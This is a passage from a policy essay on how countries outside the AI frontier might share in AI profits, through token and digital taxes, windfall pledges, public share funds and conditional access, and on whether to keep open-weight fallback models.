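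The threat may have weakened since then. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed on most countries under emergency powers, so an immediate 100% tariff might not survive in court. Politico reported that Washington was instead preparing trade investigations, including one into "digital discrimination". Diplomats told Politico that many European governments feared a clash less after Trump's party lost the midterm elections.

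*Position* proposes that groups of countries adopt a tax together, because the leading country can bully one country more easily than a bloc. It cites the EU's data protection law and AI Act, which took effect despite American opposition. A tariff on the whole EU would also raise prices for many more Americans than a tariff on Ireland alone.

Dozens of governments are negotiating a broader United Nations tax treaty that could be ready for adoption in 2027. African countries have proposed letting governments tax companies where their customers pay for a service or use it, which could include digital subscriptions. The United States has walked out of the talks. If it stays out, its bilateral treaties will still contain the physical-presence rule, and those treaties cover many of the companies that matter most for AI.

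#### Charging by the token

A token tax would apply to AI directly. Under the version in *Position*, an AI company that billed a consumer $1 for tokens would owe $0.10 at a 10% rate. Businesses that use AI to make something else would be exempt, so the tax wouldn't discourage them from investing in it. The tax would be due where the customer is, so a company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers to a tax haven.

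The token count is hard to check. A company could underreport the tokens it sold, and many models generate reasoning that the customer never sees. *Position* suggests having cloud companies count tokens independently. If that fails, officials would charge a standard amount for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model itself. According to the paper, researchers have not yet worked out how to do the first two reliably.

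A token tax is harder for a user country, because the cloud company, the model and the records may all be in the United States. The country could avoid much of this difficulty by instead taxing the customer's bill, which local banks and card companies can see.

Neither version would reach people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. If an export ban or a high tax pushed foreigners towards open-weight models, their governments could collect less. *Position* recommends an international register of advanced chips to find these users, but the register would need the help of the country whose companies design most of the chips.

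Token taxes were still proposals in late 2026. An American bill would use a token tax to pay for housing, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists token taxes among the options for American governments, along with a digital services tax and a tax on windfall profits. These taxes would raise money for Americans. If a user country also taxed the same tokens, the customer or the company would pay twice.

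### Pledges, shares and a global fund

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed the Windfall Clause, a legally binding promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits grew larger than any company had ever earned. They reasoned that signing would cost a company little because nobody expected such profits soon.

One of their illustrative schedules based a company's contribution on its profits as a share of world output. The company would give away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of those between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. World output is now roughly $120tn a year, so the first threshold would be about $120bn. A company with profits of $200bn would give away $0.8bn, and one with profits of $2.4tn would give away about $250bn, or a tenth of its profits.

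No leading AI company is known to have signed the clause. OpenAI set up a comparable arrangement in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said anything beyond the cap would go to the non-profit that controlled it. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. That stake may prove very valuable, but the change shows how a company can rewrite a promise when large profits start to look realistic. More recently, according to Saadoun, both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested higher taxes on companies that benefit from AI. Such taxes would normally go to the government that collects them, whereas the clause was meant to benefit people everywhere.

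Public funds that own AI shares already receive part of the profits, and the stakes held by Singapore and the Gulf states are worth billions. Poorer countries could do the same only on a very small scale. Suppose a country has 50 million people and an average income of $4,200, which is Latham-Proença's figure for poorer countries. If its government invested 1% of national income in AI shares, it could buy $2.1bn worth, and a 5% annual payout would give each person $2.10 a year. Senator Sanders's proposed American fund would get its shares through taxation (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026), but foreign governments cannot tax American shareholders in that way.

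A global fund could pay people according to need, but someone would have to finance it. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3bn fund to help developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing power. That is about 56 cents for each person in Latham-Proença's model, and the fund would depend on voluntary contributions. A fund that drew on taxes would need the leading country to take part. *Redistributive Policies* notes that owners of capital can escape a national tax by moving abroad, and if the leader stayed out of a global tax, it would be the most attractive place for them to go.

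### Conditions or patronage?

People who favour fences can argue that fences make sharing safer, and so more likely. Civil nuclear technology is the usual precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology. American law requires a formal agreement with similar conditions before companies can export a reactor or its fuel. Suppliers would probably have sold fewer reactors if they had been unable to attach conditions.

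AI companies can enforce conditions more easily than reactor exporters in one respect, because they can keep a model on their own servers, while a reactor sits in the buyer's country. If Washington trusted that control, it might allow the most capable models into more countries.

India's experience shows the limits of attaching conditions to nuclear exports. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The United States then tightened its export rules and stopped supplying fuel for the Indian power station at Tarapur. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, and India continued to build its own reactors. The cut-off hurt India, but it also led India to other suppliers.

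The opposing view is that a fence turns sharing into patronage, because the leader decides who deserves access and can change its mind. The nuclear rules at least come from a treaty that nearly every country has joined, and an international agency checks compliance. The American order of June 2026 rested on letters from one official, who kept the power to reimpose it. Neither Japan's agreement nor Britain's help with safety tests secured an exception. In the 1960s, Canada had to bargain again after each new American control.

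The two views disagree less about restricting access than about who decides which countries get it. A country can plan around published conditions, even strict ones, but if an official decides case by case, it can only try to please that official. Judging by the evidence from 2026, the American system was closer to patronage. A written scheme for "trusted partners", which the G7 leaders discussed in June, could change that if it set out how a country qualifies and how it can appeal.

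### Buying access or keeping a fallback

Leicht would accept the dependence. He writes that a country in Europe or East Asia that tried to supply its own AI would still get richer, but its exports would buy a shrinking share of what the leading economies produce. The leaders would have no reason to want its second-best AI.

Leicht gives no figures, but the effect could be large. If a closed country grew by 2% a year and the leading economies by 8%, the closed country would be about 49% richer after 20 years, yet its income would have fallen by about two-thirds relative to theirs. Its people might not object at first, particularly if they saw unemployment and unrest in the countries that had moved faster.

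Instead, Leicht wants these countries to offer American AI companies things they lack, such as sites, electricity, money and political tolerance for their data centres, in exchange for guaranteed use of the best models. He thinks the United States would find it hard to break such a deal, because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. Countries that host American military bases or supply vital goods might get a deal without building anything. He also advises countries to strengthen the industries that AI will continue to need, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory chips, German and Japanese manufacturing and Indian drug production.

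The June order did not fully test this idea. It cut off foreigners everywhere, even in countries whose state funds had just invested in Anthropic, so owning shares did not protect those countries' access. A host country would have more leverage than a shareholder because it could cut off a data centre's electricity, but the American government might still decide that security mattered more than the lost computing power.

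A fallback offers some protection against this, and it does not require the self-sufficiency that Leicht warns about. Suppose a country gains $100m a year from using the best American model and would gain $65m from an open-weight model that it could run itself. Without the fallback, concessions of up to $100m a year would be worth making to keep American access. With it, the limit falls to $35m. The country benefits from having the fallback even if it never switches, as long as the fallback costs less to maintain than the concessions the country avoids.

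Leicht's warning applies if the government then makes firms use the weaker model, perhaps to justify the money spent on it. A reserve that nobody has to use does not raise firms' costs in that way, but it needs enough chips inside the country to serve the country's most important users. The government has to acquire those chips before a dispute, while the United States is still willing to license them.

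Both strategies suit middle-income and rich countries better than poor ones. Leicht acknowledges that low- and middle-income countries usually have few strategically vital assets to bargain with. Many also lack the reliable electricity that a foreign data centre or a domestic fallback would need, which is one reason Latham-Proença expects them to adopt AI late.
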